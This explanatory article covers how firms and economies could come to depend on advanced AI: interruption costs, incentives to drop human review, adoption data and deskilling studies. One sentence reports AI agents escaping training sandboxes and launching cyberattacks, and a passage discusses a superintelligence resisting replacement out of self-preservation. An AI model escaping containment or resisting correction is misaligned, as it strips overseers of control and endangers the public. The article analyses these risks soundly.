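# Superintelligence and economic dependence: how economies and institutions could come to rely on advanced AI, and what would follow

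## What superintelligence, automation and dependence mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of the most capable people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the word its usual meaning, an intellect that far outperforms people at mental work "in virtually all domains of interest". Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but economists and AI researchers discuss it because it could do most of the work that firms and governments now pay people to do, and because a society reorganized around it might be unable to function without it.

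Dependence here means that stopping a system would cause large losses because no workable substitute is ready. It does not require superintelligence. Many firms depend on ordinary payroll software, and they can come to depend on AI systems of any level of ability.

### AI agents, human-level AI and superintelligence

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must outperform people by a wide margin and across a broad range of fields. A chess program easily beats every human player but doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would have to excel, and left open how anyone might build one.

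Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, offers a finer scale that helps to classify existing systems, grading a machine separately in each domain. "Par-human" means about as good as most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses. "Strongly superhuman" means better than everyone by a significant margin, and "optimal" means that nothing could do better, as with a program that never loses at noughts and crosses. A superintelligence would be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be roughly par-human across the range of human work, though writers differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify.

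An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The term describes how a system works and implies no particular level of ability. Firms already use agents.

The difference between human-level AI and superintelligence matters for economics as well as safety. If a human-level system stopped, a trained person could in principle take over its job, but a superintelligence might be doing work that no person could take over.

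### Automation, augmentation and the labour share

In an invented example, an insurance office has 50 claims handlers, who each settle eight claims a day. When a customer reports that a storm has damaged her roof, a handler reads the report, checks that the policy covers storms, estimates the cost of the repair and decides what to pay.

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person, as when an insurer's software reads claim reports and pays small claims by itself. Augmentation makes the person doing the task more productive, as when software summarises the file but a claims handler still decides. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) draws nearly the same distinction between machines and tools. An electric drill is still a tool, because it amplifies a skill that the carpenter applies directly to the house. Plywood is made by a machine,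 which people tend, repair and design.

Augmentation can also reduce the number of jobs. If the summaries let each handler settle twelve claims a day instead of eight, the office needs 34 handlers instead of 50 for its 400 daily claims, unless more customers arrive. Automation can create skilled work. Langlois notes that when automatic switches replaced telephone operators, highly trained technicians, and later programmers, looked after the switches.

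Delegation means handing a task or decision to an automated system, whether or not a person still signs it off. A handler who approves every payment the software proposes, without opening the files, has delegated those decisions even though she signs them off.

The building, software and anything else the office owns and uses to settle claims are capital. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for work; the rest goes to the owners of capital. The same fraction can be calculated for a single business. If the office earns £10 million a year after paying its outside bills, and £7 million of that goes on wages, its labour share is 70 per cent. If automation cuts the wage bill to £4 million, and the owners of the office and of the software keep the other £6 million, the share falls to 40 per cent. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If cheaper claims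 handling instead let the business grow until it earned £20 million and paid £8 million in wages, the share would also be 40 per cent, but the staff as a group would earn more than before.

### How to measure dependence

Two quantities measure how far an organisation depends on a system. One is the interruption cost, the total loss from the moment the system stops until a substitute works. The other is the time needed to restore service. An organisation can measure both during an outage or a planned drill.

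The two are connected, and the connection is steeper than it looks. Suppose that *n* claims a day go unsettled after a stop, and that each waiting claim costs the office *c* pounds a day in penalties and lost customers. After *t* days there are *n* × *t* claims in the queue, and the office is losing *c* × *n* × *t* pounds a day. Adding up those daily losses over the *T* days until a substitute works gives an interruption cost of

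*C* = *c* × *n* × *T*² / 2.

An outage that lasts twice as long therefore does four times as much damage. The formula leaves out the work of clearing the backlog afterwards, and not every service builds up a queue. For services that do, the damage depends mostly on how long it takes to restore service.

With *c* at £5, the office can pass through four stages.

**Occasional use.** A few handlers ask a chatbot to draft letters. If it stops working, they write the letters themselves that afternoon, and the office loses a few minutes of their time.

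**Routine reliance.** An AI system now reads the report for every claim and proposes a payment. All 50 handlers still work there and remember the manual procedure. If the system stops, they need two days to go back to working manually. Meanwhile, 400 claims a day pile up, and the total loss is £4,000.

**Dependence.** The office has cut its staff to 15 handlers, who see only disputed cases. If the system stops, they can settle 120 claims a day by hand, and the other 280 wait. A rival supplier needs 60 days to install a replacement, by which time the loss has reached about £2.5 million. The software may be the same as it was under routine reliance, but the office now has less fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, records and older systems that could take over.

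**Dependence that cannot be undone in practice.** The last handlers have left, and competitors have made the same change, so there are no trained people to hire. The banks and repair firms have connected their own systems to the office's. Every AI product on the market uses the same few models, so a ban or failure affecting those models would leave the office with no alternative product. All 400 claims a day now wait. Rebuilding a manual service would take three years, but the office's £10 million reserve runs out after 100 days.

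This last case applies when restoring the service takes longer than the organisation can survive without it. Someone could still physically switch the system off, but nobody responsible for the office would do so.

The office could instead keep the system running for three years while it trained new handlers, which would reduce the interruption cost to close to nothing. A sudden stop and a planned withdrawal therefore need separate assessment. But during a planned withdrawal the office must pay for both the software and a second workforce, while its competitors pay only for the software. Dependence becomes irreversible in practice when the organisation can afford neither a sudden stop nor a planned withdrawal.

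An organisation can depend on AI without depending on its current supplier. An office that could change suppliers within a week has a low switching cost, meaning that it would lose little money, time or output by replacing one supplier's system with another's. It may still depend on having an AI system of some kind.

No step in this sequence requires an AI system to malfunction or pursue its own aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such outcomes as systemic risks, which arise from the way AI combines with large social and economic systems, and for which no single actor is clearly responsible. It uses the term "enfeeblement" for people coming to rely on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Other writers apply a similar idea to whole societies. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture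 as AI replaces human participation.

Dependence is not harmful in itself. Cities depend on electricity, and hardly anyone wants to reverse that. Any harm comes from outages, the bargaining power of whoever controls the system, or being unable to withdraw once the system has begun to do damage.

### Early history of the idea

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a half-satirical letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It described people and machines as dependent on each other, since machines needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and people drew countless benefits from machines. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers thought this impossible, "the mischief is already done". His test for servitude was whether people could still stop using machines, and the same test applies to the last stage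 of the insurance office.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry a technical basis. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he noted that wheat farmers had long depended on the mechanical reaper, and he expected demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly. A decade later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) took up Butler's warning and based it on the speed of machines. Wiener rejected the common assumption that people can always correct a machine they have made. He argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, when it is too late to stop it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production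 six months earlier.

Also in 1960, Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". Langlois, who quotes the forecast, points out that Simon did not expect people to stop working. Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he expected the proportion of bookkeepers to fall and of stenographers to rise, even though computers were better at both jobs. Much of the later argument about AI and wages is about whether this reasoning still holds once machines are cheap and plentiful.

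In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a close partnership between people and computers, but he accepted that it might be only a stage and that machines could in time outdo the brain in most of its functions. The statistician I. J. Good later gave a reason why machines might not stop at the human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

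Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought Good had missed the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be a tool of people any more than people are tools of rabbits. Bostrom's 2014 book focuses mainly on the proviso about control, but it also sketches economies in which machines do nearly all the work.

This literature has a poor record of predicting dates. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found widespread over-optimism among the first AI researchers, some of whom had expected to work out within years how the human mind operates. The sceptics' record is mixed too. Langlois argued in 2002 that building narrow machines, each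 excellent at one well-defined task, would continue to make economic sense. The AI industry has since put most of its money into general-purpose models, each of which can draft a letter, read an insurance claim and write a program.

### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

The most capable systems of late 2026 are agents that run on such models. They write and test software, search documents, operate other programs and can work on one task for hours. An agent may be superhuman on Yudkowsky's scale at one kind of problem and subhuman at another that people find easy. None has shown the breadth that Bostrom's definition requires.

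Skilled agents can still behave badly. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from the sandboxes (sealed-off environments) where the company was training them and carried out cyberattacks. A firm that hands work to an agent has to allow for its being both capable and unreliable.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2061 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AIMultiple, an analysis firm, interprets more recent surveys of researchers as pointing to about 2040. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that superintelligence might be less than ten years away. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems automating programming and then AI research, with superintelligence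 following soon after.

Some of this spread comes from definitions. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing, so a system could transform office work long before it met that standard. The rest is real disagreement, mainly about whether AI systems that help build their successors will speed up progress a lot or only a little. Given the record since 1960, neither a precise date nor confidence that such a system is far off deserves much trust.

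### What present systems can show about a superintelligence

Research on present systems is good evidence about people and organisations. It can show whether staff lose skills they no longer practise, whether managers keep paying for a backup system they hope never to use, and how one supplier's outage affects its customers. These human habits, and many of these business arrangements, would still exist with more capable AI.

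Evidence from today's systems is less useful for estimating the size of an effect. If an AI claims system fails today, people can do the same job more slowly. But if a superintelligence priced insurance policies using patterns that no actuary could follow, actuaries could provide only a cruder service, and restoring the original would require another machine of similar ability. Recovery times from today's outages are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to recover from losing a superintelligence.

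The error could run in either direction. A more capable system might fail less often, maintain its own backups and train people to replace it. It might also resist replacement. Bostrom argued that self-preservation would serve almost any final goal a machine could have, so a machine might protect its position even if nobody intended it to. Researchers can look for such behaviour in today's agents. Their findings are evidence about whether the tendency exists, but they do not show whether people could detect or overrule it in a system that understood the tests better than they did.

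## Why firms hand work to AI systems

A firm usually hands a task to an AI system because the system costs less than paying people to do it, even after counting the cost of mistakes. The people who check the system's work then become the slowest and most expensive part of the process. This gives the firm a reason to check less, and competition can strengthen that reason.

### Costs, delegation and checking

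Suppose that a claims handler in the insurance office described earlier costs £240 a day, or £30 for each of her eight claims. For £1, an AI system can propose a payment, which a handler then checks in 20 minutes at a cost of £10. The office now pays £11 a claim instead of £30, and if the checked proposals are about as accurate as the handlers' own decisions, it has little reason to go back to the old method. It would probably start with claims where mistakes cost little, such as cracked windscreens, and leave disputed injury claims to people.

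The human check now accounts for £10 of the £11. Halving the price of the software would save the office 50p a claim, while halving the checking time would save £5. The check also limits speed. Even if the software worked instantly, a handler who needs 20 minutes for each check could clear only 24 claims a day, three times as many as before.

The steps that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) applies the law to the company's own engineers. As Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more of their code, human review became "a new bottleneck". Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it goes in. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that had got past human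 engineers and caused incidents on its claude.ai website.

Cutting a check can be perfectly sensible. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *q* the chance that it catches a mistake, and *L* what that mistake would have cost the office. The check pays for itself when

*q* × *L* > *k*.

If one proposal in a hundred is wrong and a handler who checks always catches the error, a £10 check is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than £1,000. The check is therefore worthwhile for a storm-damaged roof claim, where a wrong payment might cost £3,000, but not for a windscreen claim.

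The same rule means that firms stop checking better systems sooner. If only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a mistake has to cost more than £10,000 to justify the same check. If the rule still held for a superintelligence that made one mistake in a million claims, firms would have almost no commercial reason to check its work routinely, and handlers might not recognise the few mistakes that remained.

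The office also counts only its own losses. If it underpays a customer by £2,000 and she never finds out, the loss *L* is £2,000 for her but zero for the office.

### Code review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this strain on human review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

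Output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use them.

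Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is still small compared with a developer's salary.

Human review did not keep up with the company's output. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers had much less time for careful reading than before.

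The measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but note that these measures do not capture hidden defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Either many of the old human checks had done little for quality, or some of the problems had yet to appear by April 2026.

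The company was unusually well suited to AI tools, and the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Its loss of human review may also be unusual. That loss came partly from overload and partly from a policy, introduced late in the study, of approving some changes automatically. The target counted merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

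### Two firms and the pressure to stop checking

The pressure in that company came from management, but it can also come from a rival. Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims, and each must decide whether to keep its human checks. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of pounds.

| | Firm B keeps its checks | Firm B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
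| **Firm A drops its checks** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If only one of two competing insurers stops checking its AI system's work, its costs fall, so it can cut its premiums and take customers from the other. If both stop, neither takes customers from the other, both charge less, and both pay for more mistakes.

If firm B keeps its checks, firm A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. A earns more by dropping its checks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore drop their checks and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains 4 by dropping its own checks but loses 6 when its rival does the same, so both end up 2 worse off.

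An agreement to keep checking would not help much by itself, because either firm could gain 4 by quietly breaking it. The two insurers' lower profits don't by themselves harm the public, since customers pay lower premiums. The public loses only if the extra mistakes cost more than customers save on premiums.

The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse it.

**Liability.** Suppose the courts make a firm that drops its checks pay an extra £5 million a year to customers it has wronged. If its rival keeps its checks, the firm now earns £9 million a year by dropping its own, instead of £14 million, which is less than the £10 million it earns by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the firm earns £3 million by dropping its own and £4 million by keeping them. Each firm therefore keeps its checks whatever the other does. Any penalty above £4 million a year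 has this effect, even if it is less than the full harm.

If customers took £5 million of business away from any firm that stopped checking, the numbers would be the same. But customers would need some way to tell which firms had stopped, such as an outside audit, because checked and unchecked claims look the same to them.

A regulation that makes both firms check puts them back at 10 each, so the firms might welcome it. The regulation has to require real checking and not just a signature.

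Real firms compete year after year, which can discourage them from dropping their checks. Suppose each firm would respond to the other dropping its checks by dropping its own for good. The firm that drops them first then gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It has no overall gain if its managers value next year's profit at two thirds or more of this year's, as most would. This restraint fails if the firms cannot see each other's checks, or if a newcomer enters the market without any.

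If automated review catches the same mistakes for less money, both firms earn more by dropping human checks, so there is no dilemma.

AI companies face a similar problem with the speed of their own research. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if it could verify that other leading developers were doing the same, and that a pause by one company alone would mostly change which company was ahead. Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders see its choices, but its reasoning matches the table.

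### How much firms have adopted

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers any business function, such as finance or human resources. The share answering yes rose when the wording changed, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable.

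On the new question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22% planned to be using it within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. In early August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*. Most American firms are small, so the overall share was probably a little over a fifth. Firms have predicted their own adoption accurately in the past. In early 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

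The share of firms using AI gives a small bakery the same weight as a bank. Firms that use AI employ 32% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use it. But 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

A worldwide survey of managers and staff by the consultancy McKinsey found much higher figures. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, which accounts for some of the gap with the Census figures. The share of these large organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller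 ones stayed at 22%.

Although 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had contributed at all to operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

AI can also cost more than the £1 in the insurance example. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Suppliers charge by the token, a small unit of text. Tinkoff and colleagues note that the price per token has fallen, but that companies' use of tokens has grown even faster.

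Adoption has gone furthest in writing software. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. Anthropic also says its engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

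### The "normal technology" argument

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly and that organisations can stay in control of it. They restated the case that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect profound effects, but only after researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model removes few of them. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

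They also warn against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They acknowledge that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched models automatically. A supplier can sometimes speed up adoption by changing a default, without its customers deciding anything.

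Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine to illustrate their point about control. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from carelessly handing over their decisions. Liability and regulation also keep the checks in place in the two-firm example. In talks on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a future in which much human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and controlling them.

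Critics dispute the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions their analogy with the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over physical work, people moved into mental work, but it is unclear what work they would move into if machines took over that too.

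Narayanan and Kapoor write that Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that the disagreement depends on whether AI systems can improve themselves. They answer that the main barriers to powerful AI lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

So far, the economy-wide figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. Around a fifth of American firms use AI, and most of those use it narrowly. In the McKinsey survey, smaller firms have stopped expanding their use of agents, and the share of firms reporting any effect on profit is flat. Even the company that He and colleagues studied, which had every advantage, took ten months to double its output, and the gain in its older code was too small to distinguish from chance. The figures from large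 firms and from software support Narayanan and Kapoor's critics. A rise from a few per cent of merged code to more than 80% in little over a year is fast by historical standards, even allowing for the source.

The evidence on control fits the "normal technology" view less well. Human review declined quickly at a company whose skilled engineers understood what review was for. Software developers rarely face anything like malpractice suits, so this does not contradict what Narayanan and Kapoor say about doctors. It suggests that checks will last only where someone is liable for mistakes.

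Economies can come to depend on a technology that spreads slowly, as they did on electricity, which took decades. A national average for AI adoption can also hide heavy reliance in a few industries, such as finance, that many others need. Surveys of whether firms use AI cannot show how far this reliance has gone, because they don't measure how long a firm could operate without it.

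## How people and organisations lose the skills to work without AI

How long a firm could operate without its AI systems depends largely on whether its staff can still do the work themselves. Researchers call the loss of that ability deskilling. They have studied it among pilots for decades, but they have done few direct studies of people who work with AI, and the newest of these have conflicting results.

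### Practice and the work left for people

People maintain a skill by practising it, and they get less practice when they delegate the work to AI. A claims handler who settles eight claims a day is regularly reminded what a roof repair costs and which invoices look inflated. If software decides the claims and she only approves the decisions, she no longer needs to recall these things and gradually forgets them. As long as the software works, neither she nor her manager has any reason to notice.

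In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the loss of skills matters most when something breaks. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the old routine work because something unusual has happened, and it falls to someone with less practice than operators used to have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

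She saw a related problem with supervision. If a firm uses a computer because it makes better decisions than its operators do, they are poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. The gap in ability would be far wider with a superintelligence, even if its supervisors had lost none of their skill.

People can also defer to AI too readily while their own skills are intact. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" to mean accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to it when that is undesirable. Overreliance can be a single act, as when lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up, though they presumably still knew how to look up a case. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" to mean a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's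 own judgement. They argue that both can lead to deskilling.

They also used three language models to pick out cases of overreliance among 1,339 incidents in a public database. The yearly number of these cases grew as AI spread, but they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. The growth may therefore reflect wider use of AI more than increasing carelessness.

People who use AI can make mistakes by ignoring its good advice as well as by following its bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI.

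*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe potential to distort what users believed, valued or did, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Because the study covers separate conversations, it can't show whether those users later became worse at deciding for themselves.

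### Doctors with and without AI

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

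*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

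These doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten so much in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

The centres also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The suspension let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the centres had the software, although that gap could be due to chance. If AI raises detection, as randomised trials have found, busier doctors or healthier patients may have lowered the rates both with and without it. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

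A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

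| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors performed significantly differently in the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. A loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

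The two studies may be compatible, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who still used AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors in the Polish study had lost attention more than skill, and a hospital that lost its AI system could expect its doctors to recover fairly soon.

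Other results are also evidence against lasting harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations done without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. However, the team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. Sánchez, who treats the Polish result as a warning sign from a single study, concludes that researchers have not yet established how large or lasting such effects are.

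### Students and pilots

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some could ask GPT-4 anything, some used a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some had no AI. The students with ordinary GPT-4 did better in practice than the group without AI, but scored 17% lower than that group on exams taken without AI. The tutor version removed nearly all of this harm.

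These students were still learning the material, so the gap measures skill they failed to gain rather than skill they lost. The experiment covers only a few sessions at one school and can't show whether the students caught up later. Its clearest result is that the harm depended on the tool's design, because the same underlying model did almost no harm when it left students to do the work themselves.

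Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer, since autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, tested how prolonged automation affects manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the study used 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers switched off the autopilot and, in some trials, also the display that tells pilots which way to steer, leaving only the basic instruments.

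Pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work". Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills better if they actively follow the flight while the automation is on. The study tested 16 pilots and identified which skills were weak. It could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost, because it had no record of how they had flown years earlier.

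Office work is much more like keeping track of a flight than handling the controls. If the same pattern holds, a claims handler would remember how to fill in the forms long after losing the ability to judge a difficult claim.

### The Park, Kim and Han model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn the link between practice and delegation into two equations. Their paper is a preprint, meaning that they released it before peer review. *H* is human capability, from 0 for no skill to 1 for full skill. *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, and *K* is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as *H*. The first equation gives the speed at which skill changes:

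d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The term before the minus sign describes learning, and *α* sets its speed. The factor (1 − *D*) is the share of work that people still do themselves, so people who delegate everything learn nothing. The factor (*H* + *ε*) makes learning faster for people who already have some skill. The small number *ε*, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner get started. The factor (1 − *H*) slows learning as people approach mastery. The term after the minus sign describes forgetting, and *β* sets its speed. People forget faster when they delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

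The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and take work back when it is worse, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure, where *D̄* is the average level of delegation and *δ* sets how much people copy each other. Both terms contain *D*(1 − *D*), which makes change slow when almost nobody delegates or almost everybody does.

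If a skilled group with *H* = 0.9 delegates 80% of its work, learning adds *α* × 0.91 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0182*α*, and forgetting removes *β* × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72*β*. Skill therefore falls unless the learning rate *α* is at least about 40 times the forgetting rate *β*. Park and colleagues use baseline values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.03 for *β*, a ratio of less than 2, so the group's skill falls quickly.

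When *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states, to which people return after a small disturbance. They either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Which state a group reaches depends on where it starts, because each decline in skill encourages more delegation, which causes a further decline.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. They place the threshold near *K* = 0.85, where a small improvement in AI produces the largest loss of human skill.

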